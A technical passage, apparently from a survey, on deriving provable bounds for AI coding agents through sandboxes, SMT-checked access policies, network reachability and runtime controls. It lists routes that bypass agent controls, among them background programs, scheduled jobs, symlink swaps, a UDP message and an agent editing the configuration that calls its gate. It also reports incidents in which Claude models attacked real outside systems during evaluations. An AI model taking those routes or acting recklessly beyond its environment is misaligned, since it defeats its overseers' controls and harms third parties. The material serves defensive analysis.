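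Landlock allows some unlisted actions by default and denies others. For files, it generally restricts only the kinds of access that the sandbox's author lists as "handled", so that a system update doesn't break working programs. The one exception is moving or linking a file to a different directory, which Landlock denies unless a rule allows it. It also denies new Linux privileges and types of namespace until a rule allows them. Landlock's third version added truncation as a separate right from writing. A sandbox that handles writing but not truncation therefore stops a program from writing to a file but still lets it erase the contents, if the file's ordinary permissions allow that. A sound analyser has to record ⊤ for every kind of file access that stays allowed because it wasn't listed.

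### Filters made to measure

For an ordinary server program, an administrator can write a much tighter filter than Docker's general list. The kernel has a logging mode that allows calls and records them, which the kernel documentation recommends for finding out which calls an application needs. The resulting filter can be very tight, because a web server never has to load a kernel module or trace another process.

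Building a system-call filter from a log of past calls doesn't work for an agent that writes new programs. A log of the coding agent's first hundred tasks shows which calls those tasks needed, but the next task may involve a compiler or a database that needs others. The filter would still be sound, since a list that is too short permits too little, but the agent would run into failures that have nothing to do with its code. Even for a fixed program, according to the man-pages, filters can cause bugs in rarely used parts of the code, which testing may not reveal.

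A system-call filter loose enough for compilers, test runners and package managers allows nearly every call that ordinary software makes. It does little to limit which files and connections an agent can reach, so those limits have to come from mounts and network rules. The filter is still worth having because it reduces how much kernel code hostile programs can reach. A stricter filter remains useful for parts of the system that don't change, such as the harness or the program that fetches packages.

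### A second kernel

All containers on a machine share its kernel, so the bound depends on that kernel enforcing every setting correctly. Two designs reduce this dependence. A user-space kernel such as gVisor is an ordinary program that handles the sandboxed program's system calls and makes only a limited set of calls to the real kernel. A small virtual machine, or microVM, gives the sandbox its own complete kernel. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) presents a microVM sandbox for coding agents on Apple computers. To reach the host, hostile code inside it must first break out of the virtual machine monitor, the program that runs the virtual machine.

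Adding a second kernel changes which software the analyst has to trust but can leave *K* unchanged. SideKernel automatically gives the virtual machine access to the directory in which the user starts it, and Prasakis lists as an accepted risk that the agent may read, edit or destroy anything there. If /work is visible and writable, a test can delete it no matter how many kernels are involved.

### Adding the harness

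*K* covers the programs in the sandbox, but the agent's full bound also depends on where the harness runs. Let *H* be the effects that the harness's own code allows, and *P* the effects of the programs the harness starts.

| Where the harness runs | Bound for the whole agent |
|---|---|
| Inside the sandbox, with the tools | (*H* ⊔ *P*) ⊓ *K* |
| Outside, with only the tools in the sandbox | *H* ⊔ (*P* ⊓ *K*) |

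If the harness runs inside the sandbox, the analyst can intersect the harness's bound with the sandbox's, and the result can be tighter than either. If the harness runs outside, the sandbox does not restrict it, so the analyst must add the harness's effects to those the sandbox allows. With more components, the analyst limits each one by its own sandbox and then takes the join of the results.

The coding agent's harness runs outside. Its tests may do anything, so *P* = ⊤ and the bound is *H* ⊔ *K*, where

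*H* = {(read, /work/\*\*), (write, /work/\*\*), (connect, the model's service)}

*K* = {(read, the image), (read, /work/\*\*), (write, /work/\*\*), (connect, the mirror)}.

Neither set contains a write outside /work. The only address besides the mirror's is the model service's, which is fixed in the harness's code and which the owner has accepted.

Moving the harness into the container would reduce the formula to *K* alone, but *K* would have to grow to include the harness's connection to the model, which any test could then use too. The tests might also be able to tamper with the harness while it runs, so the analyst could no longer rely on its step limit or on any rule about the order of actions.

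Leaving the harness outside the container has its own weakness. The file tools run on the host, so if a test swaps in a link after the path check, they can follow it to the host's real /etc/passwd, which makes *H* wrong. Moving only the file tools into the container fixes this, because the link would then lead to the image's read-only copy of /etc/passwd. OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, has a suitable structure. Rombaut describes a small server inside the container that carries out actions requested by the controller on the host.

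Components outside the sandbox are easy to overlook. In SideKernel, the coding agent runs inside a virtual machine, but a program on the host attaches the user's credentials to the agent's requests, and the host also makes any port opened inside the virtual machine available on the user's machine. These effects belong in *H*. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes IronClaw, an agent that runs its tools in a restricted WebAssembly runtime when it calls them directly, but not when it reaches them through a separate tool server. The bound for IronClaw must therefore include everything such a server can do. The worst case is a container that can send commands to Docker itself, because code inside it can use Docker to start a second container with no restrictions.

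### What coding agents use

In July 2026, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, compared the source code of eleven agent harnesses, most of them for coding.

| Isolation of the programs the agent runs | Harnesses |
|---|---|
| Built-in operating-system sandbox | Codex CLI, Gemini CLI |
| The same, if the user turns it on | Claude Code |
| Depends on the back end the user chooses, such as a container | OpenHands, Hermes, mini-swe-agent |
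| None built in | Aider, Mistral Vibe, OpenClaw, OpenCode, Pi |

Codex CLI has the most thorough sandbox of the eleven, and on Linux its bound is easy to derive from the options that Barbaste and colleagues report. The sandbox mounts the whole file system read-only, makes chosen directories writable, and runs commands in their own network namespace. The bound on writes is tight, but the bound on reads includes every file that the user can read, including private keys. Codex also keeps a few directories, such as `.git`, read-only even inside a writable directory. A program that could write to `.git` could plant a command that runs outside the sandbox the next time the user runs git.

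Pi's developers deliberately left out a sandbox, arguing that a partial one inside the harness "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". Hermes relaxes its checks on dangerous commands when it runs them in a container, but restores the checks if the container can access a host directory. This is sound reasoning about *K*, because that access puts the user's files back within the agent's reach.

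These classifications depend on what the researcher counts. Rombaut's study of 13 agents lists Gemini CLI among those that run commands in the user's own shell, whereas Barbaste and colleagues report that it has sandboxes for three operating systems. A likely explanation is that Rombaut recorded what happens by default, while the later study recorded what the code supports. A bound on what an agent can do has to be based on the settings used in the actual run, rather than on the defaults or the available options.

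Without a sandbox, *K* is whatever the user's own account can do, and many users never turn one on. Prasakis surveyed 68 users of coding agents and found that 38.2% currently ran a sandbox and 51.5% had never done so. Among those not using one, 60% had never considered it. The survey was informal, and Prasakis recruited respondents from professional and university contacts. A third of the respondents worked in security, so the share of ordinary users who run a sandbox may well be lower.

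## How can access and network rules be checked for everything they allow?

The bound on the coding agent's tests assumes that the network rules called `mirror-only` permit connections only to the mirror. Administrators often check such rules by trying a few requests, which leaves the rest unchecked. A solver can check every possible request at once, because most rule languages are simple enough to translate into logical formulas.

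### From a policy to a formula

An access policy is a list of statements that allow or deny requests. Each request has a principal (whoever makes it), an action and a resource. In AWS's policy language, a request succeeds only if at least one statement allows it and none denies it. Let *A*₁, …, *A*ₘ be the conditions of the allow statements and *D*₁, …, *D*ₙ those of the deny statements. The policy permits exactly the requests that satisfy

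(*A*₁ ∨ … ∨ *A*ₘ) ∧ ¬(*D*₁ ∨ … ∨ *D*ₙ),

where ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not".

In 2018 Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, presented Zelkova, an analyser that uses this translation. One of their examples concerns a university course. Students should be able to read the exam, and teaching assistants should be able to read both the exam and the answers. Somebody writes two rules for this:

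1. Allow anyone to read any file under `cs240/`.
2. Deny students the file `cs240/Answer.pdf`.

Let *p* be the principal and *r* the file. The two rules become

*Y* = (*r* starts with "cs240/") ∧ ¬(*p* = student ∧ *r* = Answer.pdf),

and the intention becomes

*X* = (*p* = student ∧ *r* = Exam.pdf) ∨ (*p* = assistant ∧ (*r* = Exam.pdf ∨ *r* = Answer.pdf)).

| Request | Intended (*X*) | Permitted (*Y*) |
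|---|---|---|
| A student reads the exam | Yes | Yes |
| A student reads the answers | No | No |
| An assistant reads the answers | Yes | Yes |
| A stranger reads the answers | No | Yes |
| A student reads the class roster | No | Yes |

An administrator who tried only the first three requests would find nothing wrong. The solver instead looks for values of *p* and *r* that satisfy *Y* ∧ ¬*X*. If *p* is neither a student nor an assistant, *X* is false for every file, and so is the deny rule's condition. The only remaining requirement is that *r* start with "cs240/". The answers meet it, so any such principal can read them. By contrast, *X* ∧ ¬*Y* has no solution, which proves for every principal and file name that the rules permit everything intended.

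Programs that do this are called SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers. They combine a search over true-or-false choices with methods for strings, numbers and other data.

Administrators can give Zelkova a requirement by writing the upper limit as a second policy *U* in the same policy language. For example, *U* might allow reads only from the university's private network and allow all other actions from anywhere. If *P* ∧ ¬*U* has no solution, *U* also permits every request that policy *P* permits. This is the subset argument used for traces, applied to single requests.

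The method also catches conditions that hold when a value is missing. Backes and colleagues give the example of a message queue that should accept messages only from one source. Its condition amounts to "if the request has a source, the source is `mytopic`". A request with no source satisfies this condition, so anybody can post to the queue, as Zelkova correctly reports.

Wildcards in file names make the general problem PSPACE-complete, so some policies could take impractically long to check. In practice, Zelkova answered 99% of a million randomly chosen questions within 160 milliseconds. It runs several solvers in parallel and returns "unknown" if none finishes. An analyst who needs a bound has to treat "unknown" as "may permit".

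It helps to use several solvers because each can hang on problems that look easy. Stubbs, Padhy and colleagues (2023), in *CloudSec*, found that one solver, Z3, hung when checking whether every path matching `/sys1*` also matches `/*`. Another, cvc5, proved that every such path does, but hung on a different pair of policies that Z3 could handle. Using both solvers, they analysed more than 3,000 policies from a research computing platform and proved that only users with one role could read or write a protected directory.

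Careful reading is a poor substitute for this kind of proof. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2026) gave language models 587 AWS policies and asked them to predict the outcome of 20 requests for each. Half of the requests should have succeeded, so guessing would score 50%, and the reasoning models scored between 59.1% and 67.9%. Without a summary derived from the formula, people also struggled on the hardest part of a task reviewing policy changes, with 39% accuracy, compared with 93% when they had one. Newer language models may predict better, but predicting 20 requests correctly still leaves all other requests unchecked.

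### Cedar

Zelkova had to work with an existing policy language. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) reports that Zelkova's encoding is sound but not complete, so it can raise false alarms. AWS designed its newer open-source language, Cedar, so that a solver can give exact answers.

A Cedar policy consists of `permit` and `forbid` rules. As in the older language, a request is allowed only if at least one `permit` rule matches it and no `forbid` rule does. Conditions can refer to attributes, such as a document's owner, and to groups, which may contain other groups.

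A Cedar schema lists the types of principal and resource, their attributes, and the actions that apply to them. Before anyone uses a policy, a validator checks it against the schema. This check matters for safety because Cedar ignores any rule whose evaluation fails (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024, *How We Built Cedar*). If `owner` is misspelt as `pwner` in a `forbid` rule, the rule blocks nothing, and requests it should block go through whenever a `permit` rule matches. The validator rejects the misspelt rule in advance.

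The schema also gives the solver a fixed set of unknowns with known types. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes a translation that is sound, complete (every violation the solver finds is real) and decidable (a method exists that always reaches an answer).

Groups were the main obstacle to having all three. For example, the condition "team A belongs to team B, and team B belongs to team A" can never hold, because Cedar forbids circular membership. But a solver that isn't given this rule can generate a case where the two teams contain each other and report a false violation. Applying the rule to all possible teams would make the problem undecidable, so Cedar's translator applies it only to the finite set of entities that the policy's expressions can refer to, here A and B. That is enough, because no other entity can affect the result. Rice's theorem is not an obstacle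 either, since Cedar has no general loops and its rules can't change any data.

The 2024 proof of soundness and completeness was done by hand, but Torlak has since proved both properties in Lean for the full language, with about 21,700 lines of proof. The theorems assume that the solver is correct. On eight example applications, the median query took less than 20 milliseconds to generate and less than 40 to solve. The analysis found probable mistakes, such as redundant rules, in three of the applications.

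The production software is a separate Rust program that AWS tests daily against the Lean version with random inputs. Disselkoen and colleagues report that work on the proofs exposed 4 bugs in Cedar's validator, while random testing exposed another 21 in various components. The Rust code is well tested, but it remains one of the trusted components.

### Cedar rules for agents' tool calls

AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announces the March 2026 release that made Cedar available for agents. A gateway between the agent and its tools checks each call against a set of Cedar rules and blocks any that the rules don't permit. Software generates the schema from the tools' descriptions, so the tools' arguments become the unknowns in the formula.

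For a shop's agent, a simplified rule about bulk discounts might read:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"Discount", resource)
when   { context.input.quantity >= 50 }
unless { context.input.types.contains("limited_edition") };
```

Suppose a developer adds `&& context.input.quantity > 200` to the last condition. The rule now looks stricter because it has one more condition. Let *q* be the quantity and *L* the statement that the order includes a limited edition. The old rule is *q* ≥ 50 ∧ ¬*L*, and the new one is *q* ≥ 50 ∧ ¬(*L* ∧ *q* > 200). The requests that only the new rule permits are

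*L* ∧ 50 ≤ *q* ≤ 200.

The edit therefore opens the discount to limited-edition orders of 50 to 200 items. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* shows that the analysis reports a similarly edited policy as more permissive.

To bound what an agent can do for one customer, the analyst fixes the principal, because the customer's identity comes from a signed token that the model can't alter. The arguments can take any value, because the model chooses them. In the discount rule, the list of product types is one of these arguments, so the model could leave "limited_edition" off it. The rule therefore protects limited editions only if the discount tool looks up the product types itself.

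The same caution applies to rules that rely on another AI system's judgment. Classmethod's *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies* describes rules that compare a safety score between 0 and 1 with a threshold. Such a rule may stop many harmful calls, but unless the analyst can prove something about how the scores are produced, the bound has to allow for every score, including one that lets a harmful call through.

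A solver can't tell whether rules match their author's intention unless someone has also stated that intention formally. Mismatches are easy to make, and AWS's own documentation contains one. *Understanding Cedar policies* states that refunds must be $500 or less, but its rule uses `< 500`, so the gateway would refuse a refund of exactly $500. That mistake is harmless, but the opposite mistake would allow a refund that should be refused.

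Several systems now have a language model write the rules and a checker send back errors. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) applies this to agents' system prompts and tool definitions. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) first builds upper and lower limits in Cedar from small statements that a reviewer approves, and a solver then checks the policy against these limits. On 200 cases with known correct policies, AutoCedar produced an equivalent policy in 178, compared with 132 when the same model wrote the policy directly.

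The remaining errors can be hard to detect. For example, a rule might be meant to let only a band's members download its album. If the schema records only that a user has the role "band member", members of *any* band can download it. No later check can find this mistake, because the limits use the same schema.

### Networks as graphs

The gateway can check only the calls that pass through it. If an agent with a shell could connect directly to the discount tool's server, it could avoid the Cedar rules. Finding out whether such a route exists requires analysing the network.

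A single firewall rule translates into a formula much as an access rule does. An internet address of the older kind (IPv4) is a 32-bit number, and a range such as 11.22.33.0/24 contains the addresses that share its first 24 bits. An address *x* lies in this range if

*x* & 0xFFFFFF00 = 0x0B162100,

where & keeps the first 24 bits and sets the others to zero. Suppose the coding agent's mirror has the address 10.0.5.7, but the administrator allows the range 10.0.5.0/24. When the analyst asks for a permitted address other than 10.0.5.7, the solver may return 10.0.5.8. The rule allows 256 addresses instead of one.

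In many firewalls the first matching rule determines the result, so the order of the rules matters, as it doesn't in Cedar. If *m*ᵢ means that a connection matches rule *i*, the firewall allows

⋁ over the allow rules *i* ( *m*ᵢ ∧ ¬*m*₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬*m*ᵢ₋₁ ).

A connection may have to pass several firewalls and routing tables, so the analyst draws a graph whose nodes are services, each with an address and a port. The analyst adds an edge from *u* to *v* only if every rule along the way lets *u* connect to *v*. To keep the graph small, the analyst can merge addresses that all the rules treat alike. *Reachability analysis for AWS based networks* describes AWS's analysis, which uses several encodings and solvers to answer questions about reachability across a whole network. The paper points out that an earlier tool, SecGuru, compares the traffic that individual sets of rules admit but doesn't answer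 such questions.

Reachability is the closure of the graph's edges. Start with *R*₀ = {the container} and repeat

*R*ₙ₊₁ = *R*ₙ ∪ {*v* : some *u* in *R*ₙ has an edge to *v*}

until nothing changes. This always stops, because the graph is finite. For the coding agent, *R*₁ adds the mirror. The mirror downloads packages from the internet, so *R*₂ adds every public address that the mirror's own rules allow.

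### Permission and authority

A component's *permission* covers the effects it may carry out directly, while its *authority* also includes the effects it can cause through other components. The container's rules give the coding agent's tests permission to contact only one address, the mirror. Their authority depends on how the mirror handles their requests, so the closure may still contain most of the internet.

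| What the mirror does with a request | What the agent can cause through it |
|---|---|
| Serves only packages that it already holds | No outside connection |
| Fetches missing packages from one fixed registry | Requests to that registry, with a package name of the agent's choice |
| Fetches from any address given in the request | Requests to any public address |
| Also accepts uploads | New content for every machine that installs packages from it |

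The closure assumes the worst case, in which every service passes on whatever it receives. Let *M* be the effects that the mirror's settings permit, as *K* is for the container. If the analyst knows nothing about the mirror's code, *K* ⊔ *M* bounds the agent's authority over these two machines. An analysis of that code can replace *M* with the smaller set of effects that requests can trigger, but a flaw in the mirror's software could make that set wrong. Servers on the internet can contact other servers, so the owner also has to decide where to stop following these connections.

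The owner of the coding agent feared a connection to an address other than the mirror's. *K* rules out such a connection from the container, but it is not enough if the owner's real worry is that secrets will leave the company. If the mirror looks up missing packages in a public registry, a password sent as a package name can end up in the registry's logs.

A list of permissions can look harmless even when it allows indirect access. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) describes an "indirect read", in which one process reads a file through another process that has the right to read it. The paper represents this as a command that gives the first process the right and immediately takes it away. The table of rights is the same before and after the command, but the first process may have read the file in between. Capture sets in Scala have a similar limit, since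 they show which references a function can use but not what a remote service does when the function calls it.

### When rights can be passed on

All the checks so far assume that the rules stay fixed, but many systems let users change the rules by sharing files, creating accounts or issuing credentials. A request that the rules block now may succeed after a series of permitted changes.

Harrison and colleagues studied this problem with an *access matrix*, a table with a row for each subject (a user or process) and a column for each object. Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. Commands change the matrix by adding or deleting rights, or by creating or destroying subjects and objects, and a command may first test for certain rights. For example, a command might let a file's owner give another user the right to read it.

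The *safety question* is whether any sequence of commands can put a given right into a cell that lacks it. Before asking it, the analyst removes the subjects who could pass the right on but can be trusted not to. Otherwise, the answer for any file with an owner would trivially be yes, because the owner can share it.

Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every system, by showing that an access matrix can simulate any Turing machine, a simple abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each subject represents one square of the tape and owns the next subject, which keeps the squares in order. A subject's rights over itself include one that represents the symbol on its square and, if the machine is reading that square, another that represents the machine's current state. Commands carry out the machine's steps, creating another subject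 when the machine needs more tape. The right that represents the machine's final state appears in the matrix if and only if the machine reaches that state. An algorithm that could decide safety for every system would therefore solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

This proof depends on creation. Without it, the matrix can't grow and the question becomes decidable, though still PSPACE-complete. Purdue University's *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model* lists safety as undecidable even for systems that never remove anything, so banning deletion instead doesn't help. The question is also decidable if each command makes only one change, but Harrison and colleagues call such systems unrealistic, since even creating a file and recording its owner takes two changes.

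In the same year, Anita Jones, Richard Lipton and Lawrence Snyder described a system with creation in which the question is easy. According to the textbook chapter *Chapter 3. Foundational Results*, the time needed to answer it grows only in proportion to the size of the system. This is the *take-grant* system. Instead of letting designers write any commands they like, it has four fixed rules:

- *Take*: if *x* has the take right over *y*, *x* can copy any right that *y* has.
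- *Grant*: if *x* has the grant right over *y*, *x* can give *y* any right that *x* has.
- *Create*: *x* can create something new and have any rights over it.
- *Remove*: *x* can give up rights.

Two subjects are linked if either has a take or grant right over the other. If every member of the system is an active subject, *x* can obtain a right if and only if a chain of links connects *x* to a subject that already has it.

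Rights can pass along a link in either direction. Suppose *s* can read a file and can take rights from *x*, but *x* can't take anything from *s*. *x* creates a new subject *v*, over which it has both take and grant rights. *s* takes the grant right over *v* from *x* and uses it to give *v* the right to read the file. *x* then takes that right from *v*. Creating subjects doesn't complicate the test, because a new subject starts out linked only to its creator and so can't join two groups that had no connection before. The test assumes that all the subjects cooperate, which is the right assumption when an arbitrary chooser controls each of them.

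### Agents that create credentials and sub-agents

An agent that can issue access tokens or start other agents changes an access matrix while it runs. If arbitrary program code determines who may pass on which rights, the 1976 theorem applies, and no general method gives exact answers. An analyst can still get a sound bound by ignoring the conditions in that code and assuming that every right that could be passed on will be. This bound will often be too loose to be useful, so it is better to restrict how agents can pass on rights.

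The simplest restriction is to give the agent no way to change the rules. An analyst can check this by writing an upper limit on its permissions that excludes every action that edits a policy, issues a credential or starts an agent. If the solver finds no permitted request outside that limit, the agent can't change its own rights, and one analysis of its policy covers the whole run.

If an agent needs helpers, the harness can require that each new agent or credential has only rights that its creator holds. By induction, the whole team then stays within the first agent's rights, however large it grows. The harness can use the solver to enforce this at run time. Before starting a helper with policy *S* under a parent with policy *P*, it checks that *S* ∧ ¬*P* has no solution, which Torlak's timings suggest would take well under a second. Ravi Sandhu's 1988 paper on "acyclic attenuating schemes",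 listed in *The safety problem in access control*, describes a looser arrangement. Sandhu showed that the safety question stays tractable if the rules about which kinds of subject can create which others contain no cycles, except that a subject may create others of its own kind with no more rights than it has.

These restrictions limit the kinds of effects agents can have, but not how many. If each of ten helpers may refund up to $500, together they can refund $5,000 unless a shared counter applies the limit to their combined total.

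If a credential can leave the sandbox, the analyst must count everything it allows as part of the agent's authority, unless the service that accepts it also checks where each request comes from. Suppose the coding agent holds a token that is valid for deleting backups, but the container's network rules keep the agent from reaching the backup service. Deleting backups is then outside the agent's permission. But if the agent can send the token out in a package name, someone elsewhere can use it to delete the backups.

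## Does the analysed model describe the system that is running?

The bound on the coding agent assumes complete mediation, meaning every effect passes through the analysed layer. It also assumes that the machine runs with the settings the analyst read. Either assumption can fail even if the harness, the kernel and the network filter have no bugs.

### Routes around a check

Many companies check agents' actions with a *runtime control*, a program that compares each action with a policy just before the action happens. The control can check only the actions that reach it. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 routes by which a model's decision can become an effect in real harnesses, and compares eight designs that differ in where the control sits. One design has no control, and three put a gateway between the harness and its *tool servers*, separate programs that carry out tool calls.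 Three others put the check inside the harness, one of them with a gateway as well, and the last puts it in the kernel.

For each route and design, Toyoda and colleagues worked out whether the action passes through the control. In condensed form, they found the following ("depends" means that the answer varies with how the owner has connected the parts):

| Route | Checked by a gateway? | Checked in the harness? | Checked in the kernel? |
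|---|---|---|---|
| A tool that changes only the harness's own memory | No | Yes | No |
| A file or network operation by the harness process itself | No | No | Yes |
| A program that a tool starts and waits for | No | Yes | Yes |
| A program that keeps running after the tool call ends | No | No | Yes |
| A direct network connection | No, but network rules can block it | No | Yes |
| A request to another program on the same machine | No | No | Yes |
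| A call to a tool server over HTTP, the web's protocol | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A call to a tool server through a pipe | Only if the owner routes it there | Yes | Yes |
| A call to a tool server through another local channel | Only if the owner routes it there | Yes | Yes |
| A tool that itself calls a tool server | Depends | No | Yes |
| Work passed to a sub-agent | Depends | Depends | Yes |
| A job passed to a scheduler or background service | No | No | Depends |
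| An effect that the harness produces from the model's text without a tool call | Depends | No | Yes |
| A request to a tool server that is not a tool call | Depends | No | Yes |
| A request from a tool server back to the harness | No | No | Yes |

Five routes bypass every control outside the kernel: operations by the harness process itself, programs that outlive their tool call, requests to other local programs, scheduled jobs, and requests from tool servers back to the harness. Combining a gateway with a harness check therefore blocks none of them.

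The coding agent's file tools use the first of these routes, so a test can swap in a link after the path check. The agent could also get out through a scheduled job. If a nightly job on the host runs a script from /work, the agent can rewrite the script, and the job will run it outside the container.

Toyoda and colleagues derived these results by reasoning, with help from several AI models, and at least one detail looks wrong. According to their table, a gateway may catch a tool's own call to a tool server, but a gateway combined with a harness check never does, even though adding a second check can't disable the first. The five routes don't depend on this detail.

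### What one open route does to the bound

Suppose the whole agent runs in a sandbox that permits the effects *K*, and a control inside it enforces a policy that permits the effects *G*. Let *E*(*r*) be the effects that an action on route *r* can have. The bound is then

*K* ⊓ ( ⊔ over checked routes (*E*(*r*) ⊓ *G*) ⊔ ⊔ over bypassing routes *E*(*r*) ).

Blocked routes add nothing to the expression. But a program that keeps running in the background can attempt any effect, so *E*(*r*) = ⊤ for that route and the expression reduces to *K*. The control may still prevent many ordinary mistakes, but it does not tighten the bound. Covering 14 routes instead of two makes no difference to the bound if a route like this stays open, since an arbitrary chooser needs only one.

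The owner can fix this by having the sandbox block the other routes to whatever the control protects. For example, the shop's agent has a discount tool behind a gateway with Cedar rules. If the sandbox's network rules allow connections only to the gateway, a background program can still start, but it can reach the discount tool only through the gateway. The analyst can verify this by deleting the gateway from the network graph and searching for a path from the agent to the tool. If there is none, every request to the tool passes through the gateway. The analyst can run the same check on a workflow graph by deleting the human steps.

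The graph must include local channels as well as network connections. A Unix socket, for example, is a file through which two programs exchange data. If a program on the host keeps a socket in /work and the socket's permissions allow it, the coding agent's tests can send requests to that program through it. The container's network rules don't apply to these requests.

### Comparing a control's log with the kernel's

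To test their derivation, Toyoda and colleagues had a script replay the same 15 actions under each design, with no language model involved. A kernel sensor recorded what happened, and they compared its record with the control's log. If an action took effect without a logged decision, it had bypassed the control.

The script's 15 actions used only four of the 15 routes: tool-server calls over HTTP, tool-server calls through a pipe, direct network connections, and operations by the harness process. The derivation is the only evidence for the other 11 routes, which include four of the five routes that bypass every control outside the kernel.

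Together, a gateway and a harness check covered all seven tool calls. The other eight actions, which included starting programs, writing files, reading credentials and opening connections, took effect without a check.

The researchers tested the kernel design using ActPlane, a policy engine for agents. It also checked seven actions and missed eight: all seven tool calls and a message sent by UDP, a network protocol that needs no prior connection. In the derivation, a kernel control covered 13 of the 15 routes, including both kinds of tool call, and in some deployments it also covered a 14th, scheduled jobs. This assumes that the control watches every event visible from the kernel, but ActPlane watches only some. Fourteen is therefore the most routes that a kernel control could cover, whereas complete mediation requires a guaranteed minimum.

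Running the two set-ups together would have checked 14 of the 15 actions. Neither checked the UDP message, and one unchecked message is enough to send out a password.

*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares kernel checks with tool-call checks on 114 recorded runs in which an agent broke a rule about the order of actions, such as "run the tests before committing", or a similar rule. ActPlane, which checks actions in the kernel, detected 77.2% of the violations, while two checks on tool calls and one that screened text with a language model detected between 34% and 40%. Those three detected almost none of the violations in which the forbidden action happened inside another program.

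ActPlane's own misses came largely from overly narrow rules, which an AI agent had translated from written instructions. After the agent revised the rules once using feedback on the misses, detection rose to 94.7%, but this was measured on the same runs. In a separate test on 361 office and personal tasks, agents without ActPlane did something unsafe in 106, and ActPlane stopped 78 of these. Some of the other 28 got through because the agent changed data inside a service in another container, which ActPlane does not monitor.

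Controls inside the harness cover less. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes one that enforces formally defined policies on tool calls and on requests made through particular web libraries. If the agent's code writes directly to a network socket, the guarantee does not cover that action. The policy engine can also make a wrong decision when a tool starts several tasks at once, because the record of past events may be incomplete when the engine reads it.

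### Documents that the agent reads

A more basic mistake is to analyse something that doesn't limit the agent at all. Public registries scan agent skills before publishing them, and much of what they scan is the document that instructs the agent. In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, Taneja and Weber (2026) measured how well such documents predict what an agent runs. They had Claude Sonnet 5 follow the documents of 39 skills and recorded the 144 commands it issued. A classifier assigned each command to one of 33 classes of consequence, such as reading credentials or running code from the internet.

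Only two commands appeared word for word in the documents. For 50 commands (34.7%), no code block in the document the agent was following contained the command's class of consequence. These 50 commands came from 14 of the 39 skills. In an earlier run of the study, the figure was 36.6%.

All 50 belonged to the generic class "runs a shell command", so the classifier never rated the agent's actions as more serious than what the document contained. That is only partly reassuring, because the classifier also puts commands it doesn't recognise into this class. In Taneja and Weber's tests, it recognised none of the three examples in which the agent downloads a script with one command and runs it with another.

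The study covers one model and a narrow selection of skills, but the bound doesn't depend on the exact percentage. Instructions in a document can influence which command the model chooses, but they don't prevent the harness from running a different one. If the analysis assumes the model may choose any command, the bound derived from the instructions alone is ⊤, which rules nothing out. The study found that a real model also departs from the document, even without an attacker.

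Taneja and Weber propose a gate that classifies each command just before it runs. A line in the agent's configuration makes the harness call this gate, and Taneja and Weber acknowledge that an agent with a shell could edit that line. The gate would then no longer run, and an analysis of the original configuration would no longer describe the agent.

### Machines that should have been offline

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes a case in which the running settings differed from the intended ones. To test how well its Claude models can attack computer systems, Anthropic gives them practice targets on closed networks. An outside company, Irregular, had built some of these environments. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but the machines did have it because of a misunderstanding between the two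 companies, and neither company knew.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents, spread over six runs, in which a model had broken into the real systems of an outside organisation. The models didn't have to break out of a sandbox to reach the internet, because the route was open. (In a case that OpenAI had disclosed nine days earlier, models escaped through an unknown software flaw.)

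In September Anthropic reported that its first search had missed a set of transcripts of runs with internet access. These contained a fourth incident, bringing the total to seven runs. A scan of about 481 million transcripts then found no others of similar severity. Anthropic identified the immediate cause as a configuration error in the outermost layer of the environment. It also withdrew its earlier claim that the models had attacked real systems because they believed them to be simulated, and concluded that the models had been reckless and had explained away evidence that the systems were real. This matters a great deal for judging the models, but it doesn't affect the bound, which assumes that a model may take any open route, whatever it believes.

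Analysing the intended settings could not have revealed the problem. Let *T*(*c*) be the reachable behaviour under settings *c*, and *A*(*c*) the bound that a sound analyser computes for them, so that

*T*(*c*) ⊆ *A*(*c*) for all settings *c*.

Call the intended settings *p* and the running ones *q*. *A*(*p*) contains no connection to the internet, and that is the right answer for *p*. A more precise analyser or a faster solver would have given the same answer, because the error was not in the analysis. What the companies needed to know was whether

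*A*(*q*) ⊆ *A*(*p*),

that is, whether the running settings permitted anything beyond the intended ones, and nobody can determine this without examining *q*. The condition doesn't require the two to be identical. If an administrator had closed an extra port, the bound would still have held.

Machines with internet access may have been common even though few runs were harmful, because the model may have solved the exercise in many runs without ever trying an outside address. Thousands of uneventful runs are therefore weak evidence that a network is closed.

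In August, Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It had since found misconfigurations in its own sandboxes too, which models had used without compromising any outside system.

### How often settings and systems disagree

The best measurements come from Kubernetes, the most widely used system for running containers across many machines. Administrators describe the system they want in text files called manifests. *Kubernetes Misconfigurations in the Wild* (Ghorab, Abdel Latif and Saied, 2026) cites an earlier study that found 1,051 misconfigurations in 2,039 manifests. The paper also compares early and stable versions of 73 projects and finds that critical security problems often persisted or came back as the projects matured.

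Most such problems make a bound loose but do not make it false. For example, if a manifest contains no network rules, a sound analyser correctly records that the container may connect to anything its network can reach. A bound is false only if the running system permits something that the analysed files do not show.

In *Inside Job*, Bufalino, Martin-Navarro and colleagues (2025) looked for both kinds of problem by installing 287 open-source applications one at a time in an empty cluster and comparing the manifests with the ports on which the running programs accepted connections. They found 634 misconfigurations, with at least one in 259 of the applications (90%).

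| What they found | Cases | Can an analyser find it in the files? |
|---|---|---|
| No active network rules | 241 | Yes |
| A port is open but not declared | 188 | No |
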